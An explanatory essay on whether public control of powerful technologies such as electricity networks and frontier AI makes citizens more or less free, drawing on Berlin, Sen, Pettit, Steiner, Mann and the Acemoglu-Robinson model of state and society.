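# Does Public Control of Powerful Technology Make Citizens More or Less Free?

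## What counts as public control, and what counts as freedom?

Public control of a technology is any arrangement in which a government decides how people make or use it. Governments have run electricity grids, broadcasters and nuclear laboratories, and several now want a share in the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of public control usually promise that citizens will be safer and able to do more. Opponents warn that officials will gain power over people who can no longer refuse them.

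Suppose a government buys out the private companies that supply a country's electricity and merges them into a single state network, and that service and bills barely change. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether citizens are now freer, less free, or as free as before, because they mean different things by freedom. They may also have different kinds of takeover in mind, since "government control" covers arrangements that give officials very different powers.

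### The forms of public control

Ownership is the strongest form of public control, because an owner can appoint the managers, set prices and decide what to build and where. The French state, for example, owns all of the power company Électricité de France. A state can become an owner through nationalization, the transfer of a private company or industry to the state, or by founding a new enterprise.

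A government-owned company can still face competitors unless a law gives it a monopoly by forbidding anyone else to provide the service. The US Postal Service has a legal monopoly on ordinary letters, with some exceptions, so officials can set the terms for sending letters without losing customers to a competing letter service.

Under licensing, private owners keep the technology but need the government's permission to use it. Nobody in the United States may run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it, but they cannot make anyone build a plant. Emergency command temporarily gives the government roughly that power to compel. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can make private firms put government orders ahead of their other business, and in March 2020 President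 Trump invoked it to get ventilators from General Motors.

An equity stake is a holding of shares, and what it lets officials do depends almost entirely on its terms. The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes a mild version for AI companies, in which the state holds a small stake without votes and pays the returns into a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stronger version, which Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes as a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, with the shares going to a public fund that has voting rights and board seats. A holder of half the votes can block almost anything the other shareholders want. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, raises the possibility that a government might start as a minority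 investor and expand its holding to gain more control. A government that owns shares in a company usually regulates it too, so it may have more influence than its votes alone would give it.

A public option is a publicly run provider that competes with private ones without replacing them. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 set up a consortium to create CalCompute, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. Officials who run a public option decide who uses its machines and on what terms, but they get no say over anyone else's machines.

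Kalash would add subsidies, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes to the list, and argues that by this measure the nationalization of AI has already begun. That stretches the word "nationalization", since none of these measures transfers a company to the state. But he is right that their effects accumulate. A government that is a company's largest customer, holds shares in it and controls its access to chips can decide a great deal without owning the firm. Duties to disclose information give the state less control. The rest of the California bill, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), includes a duty on developers to report certain safety incidents. These reports inform officials but do not by themselves let them decide how anyone builds or uses the technology.

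### Three meanings of freedom

The most familiar meaning of freedom comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished "negative" from "positive" liberty in a 1958 essay. People have negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, to the extent that others do not put obstacles in their way. On this definition, a jailer makes a prisoner unfree to leave the house, while a snowdrift against the door only makes its occupant unable to. Freedom in this sense does not depend on what a person wants, so a contented slave is still unfree. It also does not depend directly on the form of government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Berlin accepted that a person under a dictator is free so long as the dictator, on a whim, leaves that person alone.

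Positive liberty, in Berlin's sense, means being one's own master. In politics, it can mean that a people is free when it governs itself. Defenders of public ownership often draw on this idea when they argue that citizens control what the state owns. Berlin distrusted the idea because rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can coerce them and call it liberation. Even in an honest democracy, a group that always loses the vote takes part in self-government but may get only oppression from it. A vote over the state electricity network is therefore better thought of as a possible protection for freedom than as freedom itself.

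Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, made a different objection to defining freedom as non-interference. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) considers someone who is poor and hungry because wages are low or work is scarce. Nobody has prevented this person from looking for a better job, so their negative freedom may be intact, yet they are not free to eat properly. Sen calls the freedom at issue "positive", but he means the range of things a person can actually choose to do or be, while Berlin used the term for self-mastery. "Effective freedom" is a clearer name. It depends on more than possessions. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bicycle, which helps most people get about but does nothing for a person without legs. Effective freedom also includes options a person doesn't use, so someone who fasts has more of it than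 someone who starves, even if both are equally undernourished.

If freedom means this, a government can increase it by providing goods and services. Sen's evidence includes life expectancy in England and Wales, which rose by between one and about four years in most decades from 1901 to 1960, but by six and a half or seven in the decades containing the two world wars. Sen attributes the larger gains to the wartime systems for distributing food and medical care. The timing suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it, since antibiotics also arrived in the 1940s and the National Health Service opened only in 1948.

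His comparison of China and India is harder to reduce to a simple lesson. China's public distribution of food and health care helped to raise life expectancy from the low forties in the mid-1950s to nearly seventy by the 1980s. But the famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people, on the estimates Sen cites, and the controlled press did not report it. India had no famine after independence in 1947, and Sen gives part of the credit to newspapers and opposition parties that forced governments to act. India's ordinary death rate, however, stayed so much higher than China's that it caused about 3.3 million extra deaths in 1981 alone. The Chinese state did more than India's for its citizens' effective freedom in normal years, but Chinese citizens had far less power to make their government change course in a catastrophe.

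The third concept, freedom as non-domination, concerns that exposure to somebody else's decisions. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop it. In a passage from his 1997 book *Republicanism*, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, he ties domination to "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". On this view, a person is dominated even if the powerful party never uses that power. Pettit's example, as an article in Prospect retells it, is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald denies her nothing but has tremendous power over her. Nora looks free on Berlin's definition, but Pettit thinks she plainly is not.

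A government can also interfere with people without dominating them, provided that institutions such as courts and elections force the interference to follow the interests those people themselves acknowledge. In his later work, Pettit calls dominating interference "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary". The control has to come from outside whoever holds the power, so a slave with a kind master is still not free.

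### One electricity network, three verdicts

Suppose the state electricity network has never cut anyone off, though a minister could order it to do so tomorrow, and the law still lets anyone put up a generator.

By the standard of non-interference, citizens are as free as they were, because officials have stopped nobody from doing anything. That would change if the takeover came with a legal monopoly, because a ban on selling power is interference from its first day, however good the state's service. Poor households are a harder case. Berlin regarded poverty as an inability, not a lack of liberty. The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed, arguing that lacking money does expose people to interference. Someone who walks out of a shop with a jacket they cannot pay for will be stopped by the shopkeeper or the police. A family that wires its house to the grid without an account will also be stopped.

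Citizens may well have more effective freedom, depending on what they can do with the electricity. If the state runs lines to villages that private firms had found unprofitable, people there can refrigerate food and study after dark, which makes them considerably freer. If coverage and prices stay the same, their effective freedom has not changed. The minister's unused power hardly affects it unless fear of that power changes how people live.

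By the standard of non-domination, these households are unfree, or at least less free than they could be, because the minister could cut off their supply at will. That power might make a newspaper editor hesitate to run a hostile story, but on Pettit's argument the editor is dominated even if unafraid. The government could remove most of this domination without selling the network, through a statute that restricts disconnection to unpaid bills, requires notice and gives customers an appeal to an independent court.

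Some philosophers doubt that the non-domination verdict requires a separate concept of freedom. Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others argue that a person subject to arbitrary power is more likely to meet interference, and often can get what they want only by grovelling for it, so non-interference, properly measured, already covers the case. Pettit and his allies reply that probability is the wrong test, since a wife is still in her husband's power even if he is so kind that he is extremely unlikely ever to thwart her. But nobody can make interference strictly impossible, since any pedestrian could be stabbed. Defenders of non-domination have therefore weakened the requirement, saying that others must be unable to interfere with impunity, or that the possibility must be remote enough to ignore. Critics answer that "remote enough to ignore" sounds much like "improbable". The Stanford Encyclopedia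 of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved.

In the electricity case, the network's clean record is evidence that citizens are nearly as free as a court could make them if freedom depends on the probability of interference, but it is irrelevant if freedom depends on whether anyone has the power to interfere. Even on the probability view, the record is a weak guide once a different government takes office and gains control of the same switch.

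The concepts overlap in other ways too. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen's account and connects it with his own. The connection makes sense because people who have electricity only while they stay in favour do not have secure access to it.

### Freer than what?

The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom concerns someone's freedom from some constraint to do something. "Citizens are freer" is therefore incomplete until it is clear which citizens are meant, whom they are free from, and what they are free to do. Saying that they are more or less free also requires a comparison with the arrangement that would exist without public control. For powerful technologies, there are three main possibilities for that arrangement.

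One alternative to a state network is a private monopoly that could also disconnect anybody. In that case, a state takeover transfers the power to disconnect people from the company's board to the government. Voters can dismiss a government but not a board, though a government, unlike a board, commands the police.

A state network can also be compared with several competing companies. A customer dropped by one supplier can sign with another, so each supplier has less power over that customer, and the state network compares less well on non-domination. It may still compare well on effective freedom if the competitors all avoid the same poor districts.

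The last is distribution to everyone, which for electricity would mean something like panels and a battery on every roof. No minister or director could then cut a household off, but what each household could do would depend on its own equipment. With a technology more dangerous than electricity, neighbours would also gain new ways to hurt one another.

A state electricity network can leave people freer than they would be under a private monopoly but less free than they would be with their own solar panels. These comparisons don't depend on whether citizens must lose whatever power the state gains, which is a separate and disputed question.

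### Frontier AI and the dispute over who should own it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, those that can handle a wide variety of tasks at or near the best level anyone has reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms. The category has no settled boundary, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) deliberately sets no threshold for size or computing power, on the ground that the boundary moves as the technology and its uses change. Legislators, however, need a definition that officials can apply. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A fixed threshold like that will become outdated. Similarly, a government that nationalized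 today's best model would have to keep building new ones to remain at the frontier.

Public ownership is now debated partly because of money. Daily Maverick's column reports the argument that the public paid for much of the underlying research and will bear many of the costs of disruption, yet owns none of the asset. Kalash puts more weight on dependence, arguing that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to rely entirely on private or foreign systems. According to Dolan, opponents worry that state ownership will scare off private capital, politicize decisions about AI and leave taxpayers with the losses if the investments do badly.

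Both supporters and opponents of nationalization appeal to freedom. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer places the current proposals in a long series, arguing that every big advance in information technology has eventually brought calls for sweeping political control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Ackerman's complaint about the companies is close to Pettit's complaint about Torvald. Whether the same complaint would apply to a ministry in control of AI depends on who could stop the ministry.

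## Is power between a state and its citizens zero-sum?

Arguments about public control often rest on an assumption, seldom stated, that power is zero-sum. This means that the total is fixed, so citizens lose whatever power their government gains. If that is true, a state that takes over a powerful technology weakens its citizens by exactly as much as it strengthens itself. If it is not, a takeover can leave both sides stronger, or both weaker.

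The assumption that power is zero-sum is far older than game theory, which gave it that name. In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (2012), the political scientist James Read traces it through ancient Chinese philosophy, Thucydides and Machiavelli. Machiavelli thought the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together only by conquering somebody else. Read also cites Benedict Anderson, a scholar of nationalism, who suspected that before the Industrial Revolution even Europeans did not think the total amount of power could grow.

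### Mills, Parsons and the bank

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was accumulating the real power in the United States. His fellow sociologist Talcott Parsons disputed both his evidence and his concept of power. As Read recounts, Parsons complained in 1957 that Mills saw power only as a way for one group to get what it wants by stopping another from getting what it wants. Parsons accepted that such contests happen, but he defined power as a society's capacity to mobilise its resources for publicly agreed goals. He thought that power, like wealth, has to be produced before people can fight over its distribution.

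His 1963 essay "On the Concept of Political Power" explains how a society could produce more power. A bank lends out much of what its depositors put in. The depositors still have money in their accounts, the borrowers have money to build a factory, and if the factory does well, the whole economy grows. Parsons compares citizens to the depositors. They commit themselves to obey laws and support policies, and leaders use that commitment to do things that nobody could do before. His main example was the New Deal, which expanded the US government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Both banks and governments still rely on the threat of coercion, since a bank must be able to enforce its loans and a government its laws.

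The total amount of power can also shrink, as wealth does in a banking panic. When depositors all demand their money at once, the credit system collapses, and nobody ends up with the missing wealth. Parsons thought that McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the 1950s, had similarly damaged American government by destroying the trust it depended on. The zero-sum case that Mills described lies between growth and collapse. If a political system runs purely by routine and nobody makes new commitments, one group can gain only what another loses.

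Parsons explains how the total can grow but not who gets the growth, which is a serious gap in his account. Read likens him to an economist who can track national output but has nothing to say about the income of a typical household. In Parsons's theory, citizens hand power to the government and then obey it, which fits an oligarchy as well as a democracy. The sociologist Michael Mann borrowed Parsons's idea to explain how the first states arose around 3000 BC. Those states could do far more than earlier communities, but on Mann's reconstruction most of their people lost out, because they could no longer escape their rulers by moving away. According to *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace, since he dismissed most of the points in dispute as unimportant. Mills could have accepted everything Parsons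 wrote about banks and still been right that a small group was taking a rising share of a growing total.

### Power to and power over

The two men also used the word "power" differently. *Power to* is the ability to bring something about, while *power over* is the ability to make others comply. Read gives Parsons most of the credit for bringing these terms into the academic debate, but Thomas Hobbes used both ideas in the seventeenth century. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", without mentioning other people. In *Elements of Law*, he treats it as the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out.

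The power to do things has no fixed total. A woman who learns to read does not reduce her neighbour's ability to read. Power over other people need not be fixed either, though it looks more like a fixed stock. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By that definition, teachers have power over their pupils, who may well leave school more capable than when they arrived.

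Two parties can also gain power over each other at the same time, as the international relations scholar David Baldwin observed. A government that sets up an efficient tax office can make more people pay, and the same people may win elections and court cases that make ministers resign or return the money. The political theorist Mark Haugaard argues that democratic elections increase total power in this way, because the losers keep the means to win next time and so have a reason to accept defeat. Read adds that this works only if the losers have a real prospect of winning, not just the right to stand.

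Power is strictly zero-sum only under a narrower definition, as the ability to beat a particular opponent. Robert Gilpin, a leading figure of the "realist" school of international relations, held that "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss". He accepted that two countries could both become richer, but thought that only their relative positions mattered politically. According to Read, such claims rest on the premise that a party's power today depends on its chance of winning a violent conflict later. This premise is plausible between hostile armies, but Read leaves open how far it applies inside a country, where violence remains possible but most dealings between officials and citizens concern taxes, permits and services.

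### Steiner's fixed total of liberty

The philosopher Hillel Steiner goes further than Mills, arguing that liberty itself has a constant total, so nobody can become freer unless somebody else becomes less free. His paper *How Free* (1983) is about how to compute a person's liberty, and his book *An Essay on Rights* (1994) contains the full argument.

Steiner starts from a strict version of freedom as non-interference, in which a person is unfree to do something if, and only if, another person's act makes doing it impossible. He then treats actions as particular events. A person is free or unfree to drink this can of beer, here, at this moment, rather than to drink beer in general, and only one person can drink this can. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review of his book, quotes his example of the 1990 Wimbledon men's singles. Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both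 free to compete in it, but Steiner denies that both could have been free to win it.

Every physical action takes up a particular place and usually particular objects. If one person controls an object and can keep others away from it, that person is free to use it and nobody else is. When control changes hands, the new holder gains exactly the freedom the old one loses.

Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, live among ten objects, each with one possible use. Ann controls six objects and Ben four. If a person's liberty is the share of these uses that the person is free to make, Ann has 6/10 and Ben 4/10, which add up to 1. If Ben gives Ann one object, the shares become 7/10 and 3/10, and their total liberty is still 1.

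Suppose that somebody invents the refrigerator before Ben gives anything away, and Ann buys one. The list grows to eleven uses, of which Ann controls seven. She has 7/11 and Ben has 4/11, so their shares still add up to one, but Ben's has fallen. Steiner points out that the residents of classical Athens could not go to the refrigerator for a can of beer. Modern people can, but they are also unfree to take one from a neighbour's refrigerator. New technology adds both to the things people may do and to the things that others prevent them from doing. From this he derives a "Law of Conservation of Liberty", under which there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty".

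If Steiner is right, nationalizing an electricity network cannot change how free a people is as a whole. It can only move liberties from shareholders to officials or customers. The reviewer adds that nobody could defend invading some people's liberty on the ground that it increases the total. Arguments about freedom would have to concern how a society distributes its liberty.

The abolition of slavery in the United States is a hard test for Steiner's law. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay on the website libertarianism.org, notes that abolition freed about 12% of the population, which would clearly have increased total freedom if everyone else's freedom had been unaffected. But slaveholders lost control over the people they had held, and on Steiner's count this loss exactly matches the control that the freed people gained over their own bodies. A defender of Steiner can still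 condemn slavery as a monstrous distribution of freedom, but many people will find it very hard to believe that the country was no freer in total after abolition.

### What sharing and joint action add

Steiner's best-known critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, accept much of his starting point. Garnett (2022) describes all three as holding that a person's degree of freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nobody physically prevents. Kramer holds that a person is free to do something if and only if he is not prevented from doing it. So Carter and Kramer disagree with Steiner about whether he adds up the freedoms correctly.

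Carter (1999) replies in *A measure of freedom* with an example that Schmidt (2013) quotes at length in *Freedom and its Distribution*. An empty room is divided into ten spaces, each big enough for one person. Someone alone in the room is free to stand in any of them, so their freedom is 10/10. If a wall splits the room equally between two people, each has 5/10, and the total is 1, as Steiner's law requires. Without the wall, each can go anywhere except the space the other person occupies, so each has 9/10 and the total is 18/10. The room is the same size, so the extra freedom comes entirely from sharing it.

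The gain from sharing the room depends on how crowded it is. With five people, each is free to enter six of the ten spaces when they share the room, but only two when walls divide it. With ten people, the others occupy nine spaces, so each person can enter only one, with or without walls. Steiner's law therefore holds when the room is full. Much the same is true of technologies. A road can carry extra cars at night without delaying anyone, but at rush hour each car delays the others. Any number of people can follow a published recipe for clean water at the same time.

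Steiner could object that two people cannot both be free to stand in the same space, because they cannot both stand there. His reviewer thinks this use of "free" is too strict. In an ordinary sense, a person is free to take a bus seat that nobody else will take, even though somebody else could. Becker and McEnroe, the reviewer adds, were each free to concede the match, although they could not both concede it. The disagreement resembles the one over Pettit's theory, where critics ask how likely interference is and defenders ask who has the power to interfere. People in the shared room have more places to go, but a person behind a wall has places that nobody else may enter.

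People can also do things together that none of them could do alone. Schmidt takes an example from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, in which a group carries a piano upstairs. But he thinks a joint ability adds to a person's freedom only if the others are likely enough to do their part. Everybody named Schmidt, Schmitt, Schmitz or Smith would be powerful if they joined forces, but this possibility does not make him freer, because it will not happen. Likewise, citizens who could in theory overthrow their government gain little freedom from that ability if none of them can count on the rest.

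G. A. Cohen's example of ten prisoners in a locked room shows a difficulty with adding up individual freedoms. Each prisoner can use a key to get out, but the door will then shut for good on the other nine. If nobody tries to leave, each prisoner is free to go, but the group is not. Citizens of a country that granted one exit visa a year would be in the same position. Kramer answers that each prisoner is already less free than he seems, because none can leave without making the others worse off. He gives extra weight to important combinations of freedoms such as this one. On his account, adding up individual freedoms can therefore capture how they depend on one another.

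Schmidt has another objection that applies directly to technology. He equates freedom with ability, so on his view better sanitation increases total freedom because healthier people can do more, while breaking someone's legs destroys freedom that nobody else gains. This will not persuade Steiner, who holds that a disease no person caused makes nobody unfree. Carter's room is the stronger reply because it does not depend on redefining freedom. A new technology adds to total liberty if people can share it, or use it together to do what none could do alone. If one party can exclude everyone else, Steiner is close to right that liberty is zero-sum.

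### Mann's two kinds of state power

Whether a state can shut people out depends on how far its officials can reach into society and whether anybody can refuse them. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes the two. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society.

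Mann compares despots to a "Red Queen" who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once, provided the person is at hand. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but in practice most were out of reach. Mann estimates that in the Near East before Alexander the Great, an army could march only about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, so even the grandest rulers governed through local notables. A modern democracy can tax incomes at source, store information about everybody and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day. But its leaders cannot openly kill their opponents or seize their property, and voters can remove them.

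Mann combines the two kinds of power to get four types of state, which he presents as simplified models that real countries only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

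Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, and enormously since the Industrial Revolution, while despotic power has risen and fallen. Non-despotic states existed in ancient Mesopotamia, Greece and the medieval city republics as well as in modern times. Mann suspects that despotism can hinder infrastructural power, since neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

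He argues that this is because the two kinds of power have different causes. A state acquires infrastructural power because a central organisation covering the whole territory can provide things that other groups cannot provide for themselves, such as defence or a common currency. It acquires despotic power when those groups lose control of the organisation after allowing it to grow. A state can therefore gain infrastructural power without gaining despotic power if its people keep the means to control the organisation.

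States also seldom keep exclusive control of the techniques that make them effective. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a way for temple officials to keep accounts, and for a long time it supported the despotism of the early empires. Simpler alphabets then made it usable by traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Techniques have also spread from society to the state. The Soviet state's systems of accounting and surveillance resembled those that capitalist companies had pioneered in the West. Mann concludes that virtually no technique of power necessarily belongs to the state or to society.

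Mann's argument is sweeping and rests on chosen examples, and he leaves aside the problem of measuring despotic power. The old empires kept losing control of their own inventions because officials took land, money and skills into private life. Writing in 1984, Mann did not know whether industrial technology had ended this cycle, since the Soviet Union could supervise its provincial agents in a way no earlier state had. He also sees the two kinds of power as partly connected. The more rules a state can enforce, he argues, the more likely it is to gain despotic power over individuals and marginal minorities, even if it remains weak against wealthy and well-organised groups.

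The state electricity network gives the government infrastructural power through the lines and meters in every home. The minister's unchecked ability to disconnect a household is despotic power. Legal limits on disconnection would remove most of that despotic power without reducing the network's reach.

### Resources and odds

A small calculation shows how citizens can gain power and lose it at the same time. Suppose the state has resources *s* and its citizens together have resources *c*, where resources are money, equipment, information and organised people. What citizens can do in ordinary life depends on *c* alone. If they come into conflict with the state, they win with probability *c*/(*s* + *c*), a type of formula economists use to model contests.

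Suppose a state and its citizens each start with 10 units of resources, and each side's chance of prevailing over the other equals its share of the total. Each then has a chance of 1/2. A new technology raises the state's resources to 40 and the citizens' to 20. Citizens can now do twice as much as before, and the country's total resources have tripled from 20 to 60. But the citizens' chance of prevailing has fallen to 20/60, or 1/3, and the state's has risen to 2/3.

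Absolute power, meaning what each side can do, has grown for everyone, as Parsons thought it could. Relative power, meaning each side's chance of beating the other, is zero-sum because the two chances must add up to 1. Citizens keep their old chance of winning only if their resources grow by the same factor as the state's, which here would mean reaching 40.

How much the lower chance of winning matters depends on what is at stake. If citizens can keep their property only by winning, they expect to keep 10 × 1/2 = 5 before the technology arrives and 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7, afterwards. On average they gain, even if a fight is certain. But a new technology does not double the value of a fair trial or the ability to dismiss a minister, so citizens are worse off when their chance of keeping such a right falls from a half to a third. The change may also affect citizens without a fight, because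 officials who expect to win two times out of three have less reason to bargain.

The formula is crude, and three of its assumptions are important. It treats all resources as equally useful in a conflict, although Baldwin stresses that a resource can be very effective in one situation and worse than useless in another. If the gains are refrigerators and vaccines, neither side has acquired anything to fight with, and the citizens' chance stays at 1/2. The formula also makes the odds proportional to resources. If a technology increases the stronger side's advantage, so that the odds are proportional to the squares of the resources, the citizens' chance is 400/2,000, or 1/5. Finally, the formula assumes that citizens act as one, which brings back the piano problem. If they can pool only a quarter of their 20, the original formula gives them a chance of 5/45, or 1/9.

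Absolute power is therefore the main concern with technologies that people use for their own purposes and that are of little use against anybody else, such as sanitation, vaccination and electric light. When a government provides them, the state and its citizens can both gain, and the important question is usually whether everyone gets them. The government can still use its control over the supply as a weapon unless the law restricts it.

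Relative power matters most with weapons, surveillance and censorship, because people use them to prevail over others. Citizens may still gain in absolute terms, as when an army deters an invader or the police catch a burglar. But the same equipment also strengthens the state against its own citizens, and greater prosperity does not make up for that if citizens can no longer remove their rulers.

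Literacy, telecommunications and computing help a family run a business and an opposition party organise, but they also help officials collect taxes and track down that party's members. Whether citizens lose power relative to the state depends on how quickly and widely the technology spreads beyond the state, compared with what officials gain from it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson base a general theory of liberty on this kind of race between state and society.

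## Can a strong state and a free society grow together?

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where a capable state faces a society organised well enough to control it. If the state is too weak, nobody protects people from one another, and if society is too weak, nobody protects them from the state. The corridor is the range in which state and society are about equally strong. Inside it, each has to keep gaining strength to keep up with the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice must keep running to stay where she is.

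MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* includes a definition of liberty that starts with people being "free from violence, intimidation, and other demeaning acts". People must also have the means to carry out their choices without the threat of unreasonable punishment. This definition combines non-interference with effective freedom and comes close to non-domination. A government that leaves everyone alone but cannot stop private violence does not meet this demanding standard, and neither does a kind despot.

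### Four kinds of state

Acemoglu and Robinson borrow Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan, and distinguish four types. Under an Absent Leviathan, there is no effective central authority. Custom can still keep order, but often by tightly restricting how people live, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". Acemoglu's 2015 lecture slides, *Political Economy of State Building*, give the example of the Tiv of pre-colonial Nigeria, whose norms made it hard for anyone to accumulate power.

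*The Narrow Corridor* uses the term "Paper Leviathan" for a state that has a constitution, ministries and elections but can neither enforce its laws nor answer to its citizens. Colombia is one of the book's main examples. Its elites had reason to leave the state weak, since a capable one might have given ordinary people something to organise around. A Despotic Leviathan, such as China, is a strong state with a weak society, while a Shackled Leviathan is a strong state that its citizens can hold to account.

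Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from the messy process of people mobilising to defend it, and he does not think that clever constitutions produce the fourth type. He and Robinson argue that the US Constitution left the federal government too weak to protect Black Americans from violence and discrimination, and that later gains followed the Civil War and the civil rights movement. If they are right, a law that limits a minister's power to disconnect households will protect people only while enough of them would resist a minister who broke it.

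### A model of the race

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turns the argument into a mathematical model with three possible outcomes. Its "inclusive" state corresponds to the Shackled Leviathan, and its "weak" state covers both the Absent and Paper Leviathans.

The model has two players. An elite controls the state and builds its capacity, *s*, which means things like tax offices and courts and is close to Mann's infrastructural power. Society builds its own capacity, *x*, the ability of ordinary people to organise and act together. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Over a short period of length Δ, they change as follows:

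x(t) = x(t − Δ) + iₓΔ − δΔ

s(t) = s(t − Δ) + iₛΔ − δΔ

Here iₓ and iₛ are the investments that society and the elite choose, and δ is the rate at which capacity decays if nobody maintains it. Investing costs society cₓ(iₓ), plus an extra (γₓ − *x*)iₓ when *x* is below a threshold γₓ, so the extra cost grows as society gets weaker. The elite's costs have the same form. Acemoglu and Robinson justify the extra cost with the history of British excise taxes. The system needed trained, paid and supervised officers all over the country before it worked at all, but was cheaper to expand afterwards.

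The two sides then compete for the economy's whole income, which the basic version of the model fixes at 1. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ stands for luck, a random number with the probability distribution H. The elite therefore wins with probability H(s − x) and society with probability H(x − s). The density of the distribution, h, shows how likely each amount of luck is. It is symmetrical and has its peak at zero, so small strokes of luck are more common than large ones.

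Each side chooses the investment that maximizes its chance of winning minus its costs. A little more *x* raises society's chance by h(x − s) per unit, and a little more *s* raises the elite's chance by h(s − x), which is the same number because h is symmetrical. This return is highest when *x* and *s* are equal. A small improvement can easily decide a close contest, but in a lopsided one the stronger side will probably win anyway, so neither side gains much from trying harder. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the pull toward matching effort also appears when the odds depend on each side's share of the total, as in the formula for resources and odds above, rather than on the difference between the two capacities.

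When the periods become very short, the choices produce two equations of motion:

ẋ = max{(cₓ′)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

ṡ = max{(cₛ′)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

The dots mean rate of change. The brackets contain the return to investing, minus the surcharge for a side below its threshold. The function (c′)⁻¹ converts that net return into the amount of investment at which the cost of the last unit equals that return. The outer max keeps investment from being negative, and the δ term subtracts decay.

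Three long-run outcomes are stable. In the inclusive state, the strength of society (*x*) and the strength of the state (*s*) both reach 1. In the despotic state, *x* falls to 0 and *s* settles between γₛ and 1. In the weak state, *s* falls to 0 and *x* settles between γₓ and 1. The inclusive state ends up with more capacity than the despotic one because an elite that already dominates has little reason to build more.

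For example, suppose that h(z) = 1 − |z|, a triangle that simplifies the smooth hump in the paper, and that δ is 0.1, both thresholds are 0.4, and the last unit of investment costs either side 0.1 + 2i. Maintaining capacity takes an investment of 0.1, whose last unit costs 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A side above its threshold therefore grows whenever 1 minus the gap between the two sides is more than 0.3.

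If society starts with a capacity of 0.5 and the state with 0.6, the gap is 0.1 and the return is 0.9, so both grow until they reach 1. The state becomes much stronger, but its power relative to society shrinks, and the elite's chance of winning falls from about 60% to 50%. If society has no capacity, the state stops growing at 0.7, where the return of 0.3 is just enough to maintain its capacity.

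### What a sudden gain in state capacity does

A government that takes over a powerful technology may gain capacity all at once. In the model, the effect depends on where the country started. The table applies the same gain of 0.3 to three imaginary countries, using the numbers above, and lists society's capacity before the state's.

| Starting position | Long-run outcome without the gain | Position after the gain | Long-run outcome with the gain |
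|---|---|---|---|
| Strong society, feeble state: 0.8 and 0.1 | Weak state: 0.7 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.4 | Inclusive state: 1 and 1 |
| Well inside the corridor: 0.5 and 0.6 | Inclusive state: 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | Inclusive state: 1 and 1 |
| Edge of the corridor: 0.2 and 0.5 | Inclusive state: 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Despotic state: 0 and 0.7 |

At the edge, society is below its threshold and shrinks unless the return on organising is at least 0.5. Before the takeover the return is 0.7, so society grows. Afterwards it is 0.4, so people put less into organising, and the gap between state and society widens further. The state grows for a while, but as society collapses the elite has less to compete with and lets the state's capacity decline. That capacity ends at 0.7, below the 0.8 it had just after the takeover and well below the 1 it would have reached without the takeover.

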